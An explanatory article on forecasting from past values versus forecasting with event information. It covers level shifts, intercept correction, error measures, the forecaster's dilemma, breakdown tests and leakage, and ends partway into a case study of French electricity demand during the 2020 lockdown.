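# Forecasting from past values alone and with information about events

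## What a forecast from past values assumes, and how events break it

Time-series forecasting means estimating later values of a quantity measured at regular intervals, such as the electricity a country uses each hour or the number of coats a shop sells each day. The series consists of these measurements in time order. The forecast origin is the moment a forecaster makes the forecast, using only information known by then. The horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the value being forecast. In a daily series, a forecast made on Monday evening for Friday has a horizon of four.

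Many forecasting methods, called history-only forecasters here, use only the past values of a series and the calendar position those values imply, such as a Tuesday or a December. They work well much of the time because most series repeat themselves. They lose accuracy when an event intervenes. An event is something outside the series, bounded in time or with a known start, that moves its values, such as a lockdown, a war, a promotion or a tax change. An event-driven period is the stretch of time in which the event's effect dominates the usual pattern. At the forecast origin, a forecaster often knows something about the event, which may be its date, type, size or likely duration, or only a news story describing it. All of this counts as event information.

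### Two forecasting problems

Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, a review that runs from classical econometrics to current pretrained models, compare methods by what each takes as the conditional law of the future: the probability distribution of later values, given the history and whatever other variables the forecaster admits. Write y₁, …, y_T for the values up to the origin T, and E for the event information available at T. There are then two different distributions to estimate:

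p(future values | y₁, …, y_T)

p(future values | y₁, …, y_T, E)

A forecast from past values alone is an average of the forecasts that also use event information, taken over every event that might occur and weighted by each event's probability given the past. Suppose a shop sells 100 units on an ordinary day and 300 on a promotion day, and promotions fall at random on one day in ten. The history-only forecast with the smallest average squared error is 120. It is 20 too high on nine days out of ten and 180 too low on the tenth, which gives an average squared error of 3,600. A forecaster who has the promotion calendar can forecast 100 or 300 with no error. Event information helps less the more of it the history already contains. If the promotion always fell on the first Monday of the month, the forecaster could predict it from the past values and their dates, and the calendar would add nothing.

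### What each method extrapolates

Exponential smoothing estimates the current level of a series and, after each new observation, adjusts that estimate by a fixed fraction of the forecast error. If the fraction is 0.3 and the forecast was 100, an observation of 110 raises the level to 103. Fuller versions update their estimates of the trend and seasonal pattern in the same way, and the forecast carries the latest level, trend and seasonal pattern forward.

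An autoregression predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values plus a constant, with the weights and constant estimated from past data. It therefore assumes that values will keep following one another as they have and, through the constant, that they will keep moving around the same average.

Neural forecasters use many past windows of values to fit a more flexible function from each window to the values that came next. They then forecast by applying the same function to the latest window. In a transformer, the network design also used for language models, the weight on each past date changes with the contents of the window, while the fitted parameters stay fixed. Chen and Wang caution that conditioning on the window in this way does not by itself specify how the underlying process changes, though it can look like adaptation to a changing world.

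A time-series foundation model is a model pretrained on many series that forecasts a new one without retraining. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a study of how to choose the size of cloud servers, notes that such a model has the advantage of having no parameters fitted to the series' old behaviour that could become outdated. However, the model still estimates the level from the past values in its input, and soon after a change most of those values are at the old level. There is also some evidence that these models lean towards the historical mean even when no event has occurred. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three prominent foundation models on simple artificial series. All three showed this lean on trends and regular cycles, where a near-perfect forecast should be easy. On an index where 0.5 means no lean, Toto scored 0.66, Chronos-2 0.69 and Moirai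 0.80.

A forecaster can also supply a covariate, another variable that helps to forecast the series. A known-future covariate is one whose later values are already known at the origin, such as a holiday calendar. Foundation models long took only a single series, but the most recent ones, as *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) describes, accept covariates directly and infer their effect from the examples in the input. They may still use a covariate poorly. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a covariate whose past values already revealed the future of a random walk, its error relative to a naive forecast fell only from 1.02 to 0.98. They found a milder case on the Delaware River, where water levels at one gauge reach another, 100 miles away, about 14 hours later. Adding the leading gauge cut the error of DLinear, a model with 840 parameters, by 24.2%, and that of Chronos-2 by 5.9%. Chronos-2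 was the more accurate of the two without the extra gauge, and they were almost equally accurate with it. Fine-tuning on artificial tasks of this kind improved Chronos-2's use of the covariate, so its architecture does not prevent such use.

When they run on past values alone, these methods all assume that the relation between earlier and later values in the record, or in the training collection, will hold until the end of the forecast horizon. The most important part of that relation is the level to which the series tends to return.

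### The damage from a level shift

A level shift is a lasting change in the average around which a series moves. The first-order autoregression is the simplest model in which to follow its effects:

y_t = m + r(y_{t−1} − m) + noise

Here m is the mean and r, between 0 and 1, is the share of any deviation from the mean that remains, on average, at the next step. If r is 0.8 and today's value is 10 above the mean, tomorrow's will on average be 8 above it. The forecast h steps ahead is m + r^h(y_T − m), which approaches m as the horizon grows.

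Now let the mean rise by d just after the origin. The series does not jump at once. At each step it closes a fraction 1 − r of the remaining gap, so after h steps it stands on average d(1 − r^h) higher than it would have stood without the shift. The forecast contains none of this rise, so its average error is

d(1 − r^h)

With r = 0.8 and d = 10, the error is 2.0 one step ahead, 6.7 at five steps and 9.9 at twenty. The error is smaller at short horizons only because the series has not yet had time to move far.

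No history-only method could have avoided that first miss, but re-estimating the mean can reduce later ones. Suppose k steps have passed since the shift and the model still uses the old mean. The series is now d(1 − r^k) above m on average and is climbing towards m + d, while the model forecasts a decline back to m. Subtract the forecast from the average outcome and the terms in k cancel, which leaves d(1 − r^h) again. The average error therefore keeps the same size and sign at every later origin until someone re-estimates the mean. Re-estimating it from the full record reduces the error slowly. With 100 observations from before the shift and 10 from after it, the sample average has moved by less than a tenth of d.

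The last-value forecast, a much cruder method, recovers from the shift without adjustment. It sets every future value equal to the latest observation. Its average error k steps after the shift is d·r^k(1 − r^h), which shrinks toward zero with r^k as the series settles.

| Forecast origin | Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the shift | either | 2.0 | 6.7 | 9.9 |
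| 5 steps after | autoregression with old mean | 2.0 | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| 5 steps after | last value | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 steps after | autoregression with old mean | 2.0 | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| 20 steps after | last value | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last-value forecast adjusts to a shift by itself, but it is less accurate when there has been no shift, because it carries today's random deviation forward in full when most of it will fade. Once the series has settled after a shift, the last-value forecast has a smaller average squared error than the stale autoregression, at any horizon, if the shift was larger than one standard deviation of the series around its mean. The autoregression is still the better forecaster for smaller shifts.

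### Forecast failure and intercept correction

Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, studied this problem in models of whole economies, where several variables are linked. They compared models that pull the variables back towards a long-run equilibrium with simpler models of the changes from one period to the next. If the shift comes after the forecast origin, both have the same average error. If it came before the origin and did not alter the growth rate, the model of changes has an average error of zero, while the equilibrium model keeps correcting towards an equilibrium that no longer exists. Their example used models of British wages, prices and unemployment, estimated on data up to Margaret Thatcher's arrival in office in 1979 and then used to forecast the 1980s. An earlier study of those series had found that models containing the long-run relations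 tended to fail badly, and that only a model in changes forecast satisfactorily.

Intercept correction keeps the equilibrium model but corrects for its outdated mean. The forecaster adds the model's latest error, or an average of the last few, to the forecast at every step ahead. In the example above, the one-step error after the shift averages d(1 − r), or 2.0. Adding this at each step and carrying it through the autoregression raises the forecast by 2.0 at one step, 6.7 at five and 9.9 at twenty, exactly the amounts missing from the uncorrected forecast. The average error falls to zero one observation after the shift, sooner than it does with the last-value forecast.

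Clements and Hendry showed that the drawback of this correction is added variance. The latest error contains that period's noise as well as the trace of the shift, and the noise builds up in the same way. For r = 0.8, a correction based on a single error lowers the average squared error only if the shift exceeds three standard deviations of the series. Averaging several errors from after the shift lowers that threshold, but the forecaster has to wait for them to arrive. The method is also used with current models. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) treats adjusting a frozen model by its recent errors as intercept correction under another name. It proposes weighting the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts by their realised losses, so that a harmful correction loses influence.

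Modelling a past shift explicitly can make forecasts worse. In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) fitted a first-order autoregression to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, a period that includes the lockdowns and the largest fall on record. They then forecast one month ahead from January 2021 to June 2022. The plain model forecast well, even though it described the past very poorly. When they added indicator variables for the breaks, three for single months and four for steps in the level, the model tracked the collapse closely but forecast very badly.

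The factor 1 − r^h is part of the explanation. Leaving a shift out of a model pushes the estimate of r towards 1, because a highly persistent series is the closest match the model allows to a series that has moved and stayed at its new level. An r near 1 makes 1 − r^h small, so the autoregression becomes close to a last-value forecast. The version with indicators lost this accidental protection. It may also have misdescribed the lockdown as steps in the level when the month-to-month dynamics had changed as well. Putting an event into a model in the wrong form can make forecasts worse, even when the forecaster knows that it happened and when. Castle and colleagues mention overfitting and bad luck with the starting date as further possibilities. Their remedy lets each step indicator alter r as well as the level, which can markedly improve forecasts where the dynamics did change.

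### The damage from a temporary event

Methods that adapt quickly to a level shift also carry the effect of a temporary event into forecasts for the days after it ends. Suppose a promotion tripled a shop's sales last Thursday. A method that repeats the value from the same day of the previous week forecasts triple sales for the following Thursday, when there is no promotion. A last-value forecast made on the evening of the promotion predicts the same high sales for every day ahead. Retailers therefore often remove past promotions from the data before fitting a model.

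Exponential smoothing spreads the error from an event over several forecasts. With a smoothing fraction of 0.3, a one-day spike leaves 30% of its height in the next forecast and 21% in the one after. After a lasting shift, 70% of the change is still missing from the next forecast and 49% from the one after. A higher fraction adjusts to lasting shifts faster but lets more of a spike into the next forecast.

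Intercept correction does worst with a one-off spike. In the autoregression with r = 0.8, a spike of 10 at the forecast origin puts the corrected forecast 18 above the mean one step ahead and 37 above it five steps ahead, because a level shift of 50 would have produced the same single-period error of 10.

A level shift and a spike call for opposite responses, but past values cannot distinguish them at the first unusual observation. A few more observations will usually show which it is, but someone forecasting today does not have them. A forecaster who knows that the cause was a three-day promotion, or a permanent change in the law, can choose the right response at once. In *Robust Forecasting*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2020) formally analyze a related problem for outcomes that fall into a limited number of categories. If the process may break at the forecast origin, a set of forecast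 distributions remains possible even when its past behavior is known perfectly. They choose the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. This is sensible when event information is unavailable, though it guards against breaks that mostly will not happen.

### A controlled test of three methods

In real data, a level shift occurs alongside other changes, which makes its effect hard to isolate. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) isolates it with artificial series. The team, from the forecasting software company Nixtla, generated panels of 300 monthly series, each 144 observations long. They then copied each series and added one level shift of three times the series' median standard deviation, leaving the two versions identical up to the shift. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions, and the difference in scaled error measures how much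 the shift worsened the forecasts. The team repeated this for shifts at various distances from the forecast origin.

Seasonal Naive, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, was unaffected unless the break fell within the twelve months before the forecast origin. If the break came six months before the origin, the first six of the twelve months it copies are still at the old level. It copies those six months twice over the eighteen forecasts, so twelve forecasts are wrong by the full shift.

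AutoETS automatically selects a version of exponential smoothing and fits it to the whole history. Its error rose slightly for any break six or more months back. When the break was exactly six months back, it performed far better than the other two.

NHITS, a neural network, took only the last 18 months as input here. A break before that window barely affected its forecasts, but one inside it made them much worse, presumably because few of the windows it was trained on had a step in the middle.

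The team describes these results as expected. Nothing else varied between the copies, so each pattern of failure comes from how the method uses its history. The results also qualify the derivation above, in which the autoregression with a frozen mean stays wrong indefinitely. These three methods all recover, at speeds that depend on their memory, and this limits how long event information is useful. If a method is back to normal six months after a shift, knowing about the shift helps for about six months. The experiment used one small neural network, so it does not establish how large foundation models behave after a shift.

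### Three kinds of event

How much event information can improve a forecast depends on what was known at the origin and on whether anything similar is on record.

**Scheduled events that have happened before** include public holidays, regular sales and most promotions, such as those in the shop's calendar. The forecaster knows the date in advance and can estimate the effect from earlier instances. The model receives this information as a known-future covariate, often a column with ones on event days and zeros on other days, and learns its weight as it would for any other covariate.

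**Known events unlike anything on record** are harder. On the eve of a country's first national lockdown, everyone knows that it is coming, but the column of zeros and ones has no earlier 1 from which to estimate an effect. One option is to borrow from a similar past episode. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), on the failure of inflation forecasts in 2021, does this through intercept correction. It takes the errors that a simple model made in forecasting 1970s inflation and adds them, horizon by horizon, to the present forecast. Another option is to borrow from other series that have been through a comparable shock, as the software package *postshock* (2026) does. Unlike ordinary intercept correction, a borrowed correction can be applied before an error appears in the series itself. Its weak point is the choice of precedent. The basic version in the inflation study uses a single reference window,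 from February 1978 to January 1979, which the study calls somewhat arbitrary. A second version averages the errors over many origins instead.

Forecasts made before **unannounced events**, such as an earthquake or a surprise attack, cannot use information about them. The first miss is therefore the same for everyone, except forecasters who had allowed for the risk with wider margins. By the next morning, the event's date and type are public, but the size and duration of its effect are still unknown. From then on, a forecaster who uses information about the event can forecast better than one who relies only on new values of the series, though this advantage shrinks with each new observation.

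## How forecast error is measured over short and long horizons and in event periods

Evaluators compare a history-only forecast with one that uses event information by measuring the error of each. The result can depend on the error measure, the horizon, and how the evaluator decides which days belong to the event.

### Error measures

Write y_t for the outcome, ŷ_t for the forecast, e_t = y_t − ŷ_t for the error and n for the number of forecasts. The two most common measures are the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error:

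MAE = (1/n) Σ |e_t|

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ e_t² )

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a few event days can dominate the RMSE. The choice of measure also changes which forecast is best. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that absolute error favours a forecast of the median and squared error a forecast of the mean. The shop with random promotions sells 100 units on 90% of days and 300 on the rest, so its median is 100 and its mean is 120. Without the promotion calendar, the forecast with the lowest MAE is 100 every day, which ignores the promotions. Its MAE is 20, compared with 36 for a constant forecast of 120.

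The mean absolute percentage error divides each error by that day's outcome. The weighted version divides the total error by the total outcome:

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |e_t| / |y_t|

WMAPE = 100 × Σ |e_t| / Σ |y_t|

An error of a given size raises MAPE more when actual values are low. If a lockdown cuts the shop's sales from 100 to 20, a forecast of 100 is wrong by 400%. If a promotion raises them to 300, the same forecast is wrong by only 67%, although it misses by 200 units instead of 80. MAPE is undefined on a day with no sales. WMAPE is steadier as long as there are few days with low sales. Over nine ordinary days with sales of 100 and errors of 5, plus one lockdown day, MAPE is 44.5% and WMAPE is 13.6%. If the lockdown lasts for the whole test period, both are 400%.

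The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE by the average error that a simple repeating forecast made in the data before the origin T:

MASE = MAE / Q, where Q = (1/(T − s)) Σ |y_t − y_{t−s}|, summed from t = s + 1 to T

Here s is the length of the season, such as 7 for daily data with a weekly pattern. MASE depends on how calm the reference period was. An MAE of 20 gives a MASE of 4 if the reference year was quiet and Q was 5, but 2 if an earlier shock had raised Q to 10. Q comes from the period before the event, when repeating the past was more accurate, so a MASE above 1 during the event does not mean that the repeating forecast would have done better.

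Some forecasters give a whole probability distribution instead of one number. Let F(z) be the probability they give to an outcome of z or less. The continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is simply the absolute error. Suppose the shop's forecaster, still without the calendar, gives a 90% probability to 100 and 10% to 300. F is then 0.9 everywhere between those values. The score is 0.1² × 200 = 2 on an ordinary day and 0.9² × 200 = 162 on a promotion day, which averages 18. That is slightly better than the 20 of the forecaster who always says 100. CRPS is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best average score by giving the distribution they actually believe.

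MAE, RMSE and CRPS are in the units of the series. If an event doubles both the level of a series and its ordinary fluctuations, forecasts that are as accurate as before in relative terms will have twice the error on all three measures.

### Forecast origins and horizons

A single forecast is weak evidence of a method's accuracy, so evaluators usually repeat the test from successive past dates and average the errors. In this procedure, called rolling-origin evaluation, they can refit the model at each date or leave it fixed. Most tests of time-series foundation models don't do this. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that these tests typically use many series but split each into past and future only once.

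With N origins, the error at horizon h is

MAE_h = (1/N) Σ |y_{o+h} − ŷ_{o+h|o}|, summed over the origins o

where ŷ_{o+h|o} is the forecast made at o for h steps later. Many studies report only the average of MAE_1 to MAE_H over a forecast window of H steps. In the level-shift example of the previous section, the average over the whole twenty-step window is 8.0, which is a poor description of the forecast for tomorrow, with its average error of 2.0.

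Forecast error depends on how soon after the forecast origin an event occurs. If a series moves to a new level the day after the origin, a forecaster who did not know about the change misses all seven daily values in a one-week forecast, but only the last value if the move comes on the seventh day. When a test uses one origin per series, this difference in error is due to chance.

Using daily origins removes this luck but counts one event many times. A forecast misses the move if its origin is before the change and its target date is on or after it, so each event produces h such forecasts at horizon h. Even a method that adapts completely after one observation therefore makes one bad forecast at horizon 1 and seven at horizon 7, for a total of 28 across horizons 1 to 7. This repeated counting causes some of the usual growth of error with horizon.

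### What an average over the year hides

Suppose a year has 340 ordinary days and 25 event days. Method A has an error of 2 on every ordinary day and 20 on every event day. Method B has errors of 1.5 and 22.

| Method | Ordinary days | Event days | MAE for the year | RMSE for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 3.23 | 5.58 |
| A with its event error halved | 2 | 10 | 2.55 | 3.25 |
| B | 1.5 | 22 | 2.90 | 5.94 |

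Halving the error on every event day would be a great success in practice, but it would lower the MAE for the year only from 3.23 to 2.55. Method B has a lower MAE than Method A even though it is worse on event days. Method A has the lower RMSE, but RMSE also combines event days and other days into one number. The simplest solution is to report the error separately for each.

*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) argues that standard benchmarks favor models with low overall error, while robustness tests mostly add random noise or delete random values. Neither kind of random change resembles an event, which can affect several related series at once and alter how they move together.

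The contrast is much starker in traffic forecasting than in the invented example above. In a June 2026 workshop paper, *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues tested three foundation models on speeds from road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. For Bay Area forecasts 60 minutes ahead, the average error was 3 mph, but errors were near 11 mph in transitions between free-flowing and congested traffic. In Los Angeles the contrast was smaller, at about 6 mph overall and 10 mph in transitions. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) cite the Bay Area figures in *Severe but Harmless*. Wang and colleagues chose sensors that were often congested, so neither result describes the whole road network.

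The definition of a transition matters more. Wang and colleagues sorted each forecast period by the speeds that actually occurred in it. They called it free flow if every reading was above 55 mph, congestion if every reading was below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise. Suppose that traffic breaks down on one in ten mornings of a certain kind, and that nobody can tell in advance which one. A forecast of free flow is right on the other nine, which go into the free-flow group. The one miss goes into the transition group and raises the average error there. Some of the 11 mph therefore comes from the way the periods were sorted.

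The ranges given by one model, Chronos-Bolt, should have contained the actual speed 90% of the time, but in Bay Area transitions they contained it only 55% of the time. Sorting by outcome lowers that figure for any method, but it does not explain the whole shortfall, because a simple baseline reached 82% on the same cases. The baseline drew its forecasts from the speeds that had followed similar readings at the same sensor. The models' ranges tended to fall around 30 to 45 mph, speeds that traffic rarely holds for long, when the real possibilities were near 65 or near 15.

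### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues call the general problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only after an extreme event, a forecaster who always predicts extremes will score best, so an honest forecaster has to choose between being accurate and being rated well.

They showed this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and used it as the forecast. The extremist also knew it but always added 2.5 to it.

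| Forecaster | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, outcomes above 1.64 (about the top 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. The same reversal occurs with squared error and CRPS. It disappears when most of the variation is predictable, so the danger of being misled by it is greatest for events whose effects are hard to foresee.

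Suppose an evaluator multiplies each probability forecast's score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. A forecaster whose true belief is the distribution g(y) then gets the best average score by reporting a distribution proportional to w(y)g(y) instead. If the weight is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, the best-scoring forecast treats an outcome above the threshold as certain.

Milder versions are common in business. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, points out that if a supermarket looks up the products that sold nothing yesterday, it will find that every forecast for them was too high, because expected sales are always above zero. He suggests grouping products by forecast instead. If the forecaster expected 50 units for each of 200 products, their sales should average about 50, however much they varied individually.

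For events, the equivalent remedy is to fix the event window using information available at the forecast origin. The evaluator might take every promotion in the calendar, or the 30 days after each lockdown announcement. The list has to include announcements that turned out to have little effect, because errors on those reveal whether a forecaster overreacts to news. Within any group formed this way, the forecast that makes the best use of what was known at the origin still has the lowest expected error. Case studies of famous shocks only partly meet this standard. Public announcements may set the dates of the window, but people chose to study the shock because its effects were large.

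The other remedy is to weight the score differently. In the threshold-weighted CRPS, the weight depends on the threshold z instead of on the outcome:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

With w(z) = 1 above 1.64 and 0 below, this score measures how well the forecaster judged the chance of each extreme level, on ordinary days as well as extreme ones. A false alarm now worsens the score. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. The forecaster who always gave the same distribution around 0 scored 0.019, almost as good as perfect. Weighting therefore removes the perverse incentive, but it doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell two reasonable forecasters apart. Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests using weighted scores were generally no better at finding the superior forecaster than tests using ordinary scores. They saw no obvious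 way to adapt the existing measures for forecasts of a single number.

### A score with its own weight for the event

Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Context is Key*, needed a score for forecasts that use written information, such as a notice that a cash machine will be out of service for three days. The notice tells the forecaster a great deal about those three days and very little about the rest. Their region-of-interest CRPS (RCRPS) therefore divides the forecast window into the steps that the text bears on, called the region of interest, and all the others:

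RCRPS = α × [ ½ × (average CRPS inside the region) + ½ × (average CRPS outside it) + β × (penalty for breaking a stated constraint) ]

In a window of 24 steps with three event steps, each event step has a weight of 1/6, seven times the 1/42 given to each ordinary step. If the text is relevant to every step, all steps have the same weight. The penalty applies when a forecast breaks a limit given in the text, such as a maximum capacity, and grows with the size of the violation. The factor α puts tasks with different units on a common scale. Williams and colleagues set β to 10, which makes violations count heavily. They also capped the score at 5 for forecasts that missed by at least five times the range of the actual values, so that a few very bad forecasts would not dominate the average.

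In the invented year above, weighting the two kinds of day equally gives method A a score of 11.0 and method B 11.75, so the ranking now agrees with performance in events. Halving A's event error clearly improves its score, to 6.0. The score avoids the forecaster's dilemma because the region is chosen from the text and not from the outcome. Equal weighting is still a choice, and a company with one bad week a year may reasonably want different weights.

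Error within the region of interest can also be used to isolate the value of the event information. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts from the same language model with and without the text, and measures the percentage fall in CRPS within that region. It counts a task as improved if CRPS falls by at least 50%, and repeats the analysis with cut-offs from 30% to 80%. Because both forecasts come from the same model, the improvement cannot be attributed to a better forecasting model.

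### Whether larger shifts cause larger errors

Bishi and colleagues tested whether measuring how unusual the data look could show evaluators when forecasts get worse. They used two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on three traffic datasets. In each dataset they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and sensors in one area with sensors elsewhere, for nine shifts in total. They measured the size of each shift by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is roughly the average amount by which the readings in one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. Then they checked how much the models' MAE changed.

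Larger shifts did not bring larger errors. In seven of the nine cases the models did as well or better after the shift, and the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the increase in error was −0.47, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine cases. The clearest failure came on weekends, the smallest shift in LargeST-SD, a dataset of vehicle counts at 15-minute intervals. Weekends raised the error of Chronos-2 by 29% and that of TimesFM by 8%. The largest shift in that dataset, from peak to off-peak hours, lowered both errors by about a third. When error was measured as a percentage, however, Chronos-2 did 63% worse off-peak, because its errors were divided by smaller vehicle counts.

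This is because these models subtract the mean of the input window, divide by its standard deviation, make the forecast, and then reverse both steps. If both the input and the outcome are b units higher in one regime than in another, the forecast is also b units higher and the error is the same, but the Wasserstein distance grows with b.

These results are consistent with the formula d(1 − r^h) from the previous section, in which the error grows in proportion to the shift. In that case the shift came after the forecast origin, so the input was still at the old level. Bishi and colleagues studied differences that recur every day or every week, with no unexpected events. The weekend failure also broadly fits the formula's logic. Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but by only 2% on Sundays. Its input covered 128 hours, a little over five days, so it consisted almost entirely of weekdays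 on Saturday morning but included all of Saturday on Sunday. This may account for much of the difference. The increase in error also grew with the horizon, reaching 51% at three hours.

Choosing the forecasting method by date alone greatly reduced weekend error. A rule that used Chronos-2 on weekdays and a plain historical average at weekends had a weekend MAE of 21.57, against 26.14 for Chronos-2 and 23.82 for TimesFM. An add-on that adapted Chronos-2 to each input window, without information about the day, raised the weekend MAE to 27.80. The add-on had improved forecasts on weekdays, which it was trained on. Networks trained on data that included weekends had the lowest weekend MAE, about 16 to 18.

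### Testing for a forecast breakdown

An evaluator may also want to know whether a model has stopped working at all. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as forecast performance that is significantly worse than the model's fit to the data used to estimate it. Let L_t be the loss from the forecast for time t, such as its squared error, and L̄ the average loss in the estimation sample. The difference L_t − L̄ is the surprise loss. The test statistic is

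√n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂

where σ̂ is an estimate of the variability of the losses that allows for correlation over time. A value above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level. The cause can be a level shift, but it can also be a period of larger random fluctuations, which no forecaster could have avoided.

This test can miss a short event. Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, showed that, for a model estimated once, it amounts to testing for a single change in average loss on the date the estimation sample ends. If the errors rise much later, or rise and then fall back, averaging dilutes the change. Their alternative tries many end dates for the estimation sample, tests the later losses for a break each time, and uses the strongest result. They also recommend testing a model that is not re-estimated, because re-estimation usually improves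 forecasts after a change and so makes the change harder to detect.

Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024), in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, adapted this method to series whose shocks fade very slowly and applied it to daily electricity prices. In all five European countries they studied, forecasts broke down between late July and late November 2021, as energy demand exceeded supply after the pandemic. Starting the event window at Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 would therefore have counted months of failing forecasts as ordinary. In the United States, only two of five price series showed a break at the 5% level. The test can detect only one break, so it cannot show whether the invasion caused another. A break date found from the errors is useful for diagnosis, but scoring methods on a window chosen that way would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

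The theory behind these tests assumes many observations before and after the break. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) warn in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy* that in small samples the usual tests often miss real breakdowns because they are set so strictly to avoid false alarms. They propose setting the test's strictness according to how much harm a missed break would do.

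### Why the sample size is the number of events

If twenty-five event days all belong to one lockdown, they are closer to a single observation, because a forecaster who misjudged the lockdown's effect on the first day will probably be wrong in the same direction on the others.

Suppose there are K events of m days each. Let the average error differ between events with a variance of B, and let the errors within an event vary from day to day with a variance of W. The variance of the overall average is then

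B/K + W/(Km)

Longer events shrink only the second term. With five events of five days, B = 64 and W = 16, the standard error is 3.7. Treating the 25 days as independent would give 1.8, about half the true figure. With one event of 25 days, the standard error is 8.0, and the evaluator cannot estimate it from the data, because measuring how events differ takes more than one event.

The Diebold-Mariano test, the usual way to compare two forecasters, is open to this mistake. It divides the average difference between their scores by its standard error. In the version that Lerch and colleagues describe first, the standard error for forecasts k steps ahead allows for correlation over k − 1 steps, so for one-day-ahead forecasts it allows for none, even during a month-long event.

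Adding more series helps less than it seems to, because one lockdown affects every shop at once. In the traffic study, Bishi and colleagues resampled the 716 LargeST-SD sensors and found the same agreement between the models' weekday and weekend rankings every time, so the result appeared certain. When they resampled days instead, the 95% interval for that agreement ran from 0.20 to 0.47, where 1 means identical rankings. The interval for Chronos-2's loss of accuracy at weekends was 13% to 45%, and the interval for TimesFM's was −2% to 20%, which includes zero.

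### Leakage

All of these measures assume that the forecaster had no information from after the origin. Leakage occurs when such information gets into the test. In tests with written information, the obvious sources of leakage are articles published after the origin and language models whose training text already describes how the event turned out.

Models that take only numbers as input can have the same problem. Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, where the training data included the test data themselves, from indirect leakage, where the training data included related series from the same period. Suppose a model trained on German share prices through the crash of early 2020 is tested on American share prices for the same weeks. It is no longer forecasting from history alone in any useful sense, even if its training data included no American prices. Indirect leakage is a particular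 problem for tests on major events, because such events affect thousands of series at once.

Direct leakage is also hard to rule out. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the training and testing of 22 foundation models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. Datasets also circulate under several names and in rescaled versions, so checking titles is not enough. Bishi and colleagues report that the Bay Area traffic data are in the published training collection of Moirai, one of the three models that Wang and colleagues tested. Moirai still had the highest error of the three in transitions, at 11.3 mph. The safest test uses outcomes that do not exist yet. The M6 forecasting competition did this by having entrants forecast the future values of financial assets.

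## French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

France's first national lockdown took effect at midday on 17 March 2020. Over the next two weeks the country used 15 to 20% less electricity than in an ordinary March, and weekday demand resembled that of a public holiday, as Degremont and Beeker (2020) reported. Power companies can store little electricity, so they plan production from forecasts of demand. The main French supplier, Électricité de France (EDF), relied on a type of model that normally had an error of around 1%. In the first weeks of lockdown the error rose to around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts.

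*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested ways to reduce that error. The three researchers, all at EDF, had no earlier French lockdown to learn from.

### The additive model and its errors

EDF's main forecasting tool is a generalized additive model (GAM), which treats demand as a sum of separate effects:

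y_t = β₀ + f₁(x_{t,1}) + … + f_d(x_{t,d}) + noise

Each x is an input, and each f is a smooth curve that describes how demand varies with that input. The researchers fitted one such model to each of the 48 half-hours of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019. The inputs were:

- the day of the week, the time of year, whether summer time was in force, and a long-run trend
- the temperature, with several smoothed versions that reflect the preceding days
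- demand at the same time one day earlier and one week earlier

The GAM uses temperature, so it does not forecast strictly from past values alone. But none of its inputs described the lockdown, so it had no information about that event.

Its MAPE was 1.39% between September 2019 and 15 March 2020, 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, and 3.12% from 16 April to 7 June. The researchers counted 16 March as the first day of lockdown because demand had already changed by then.

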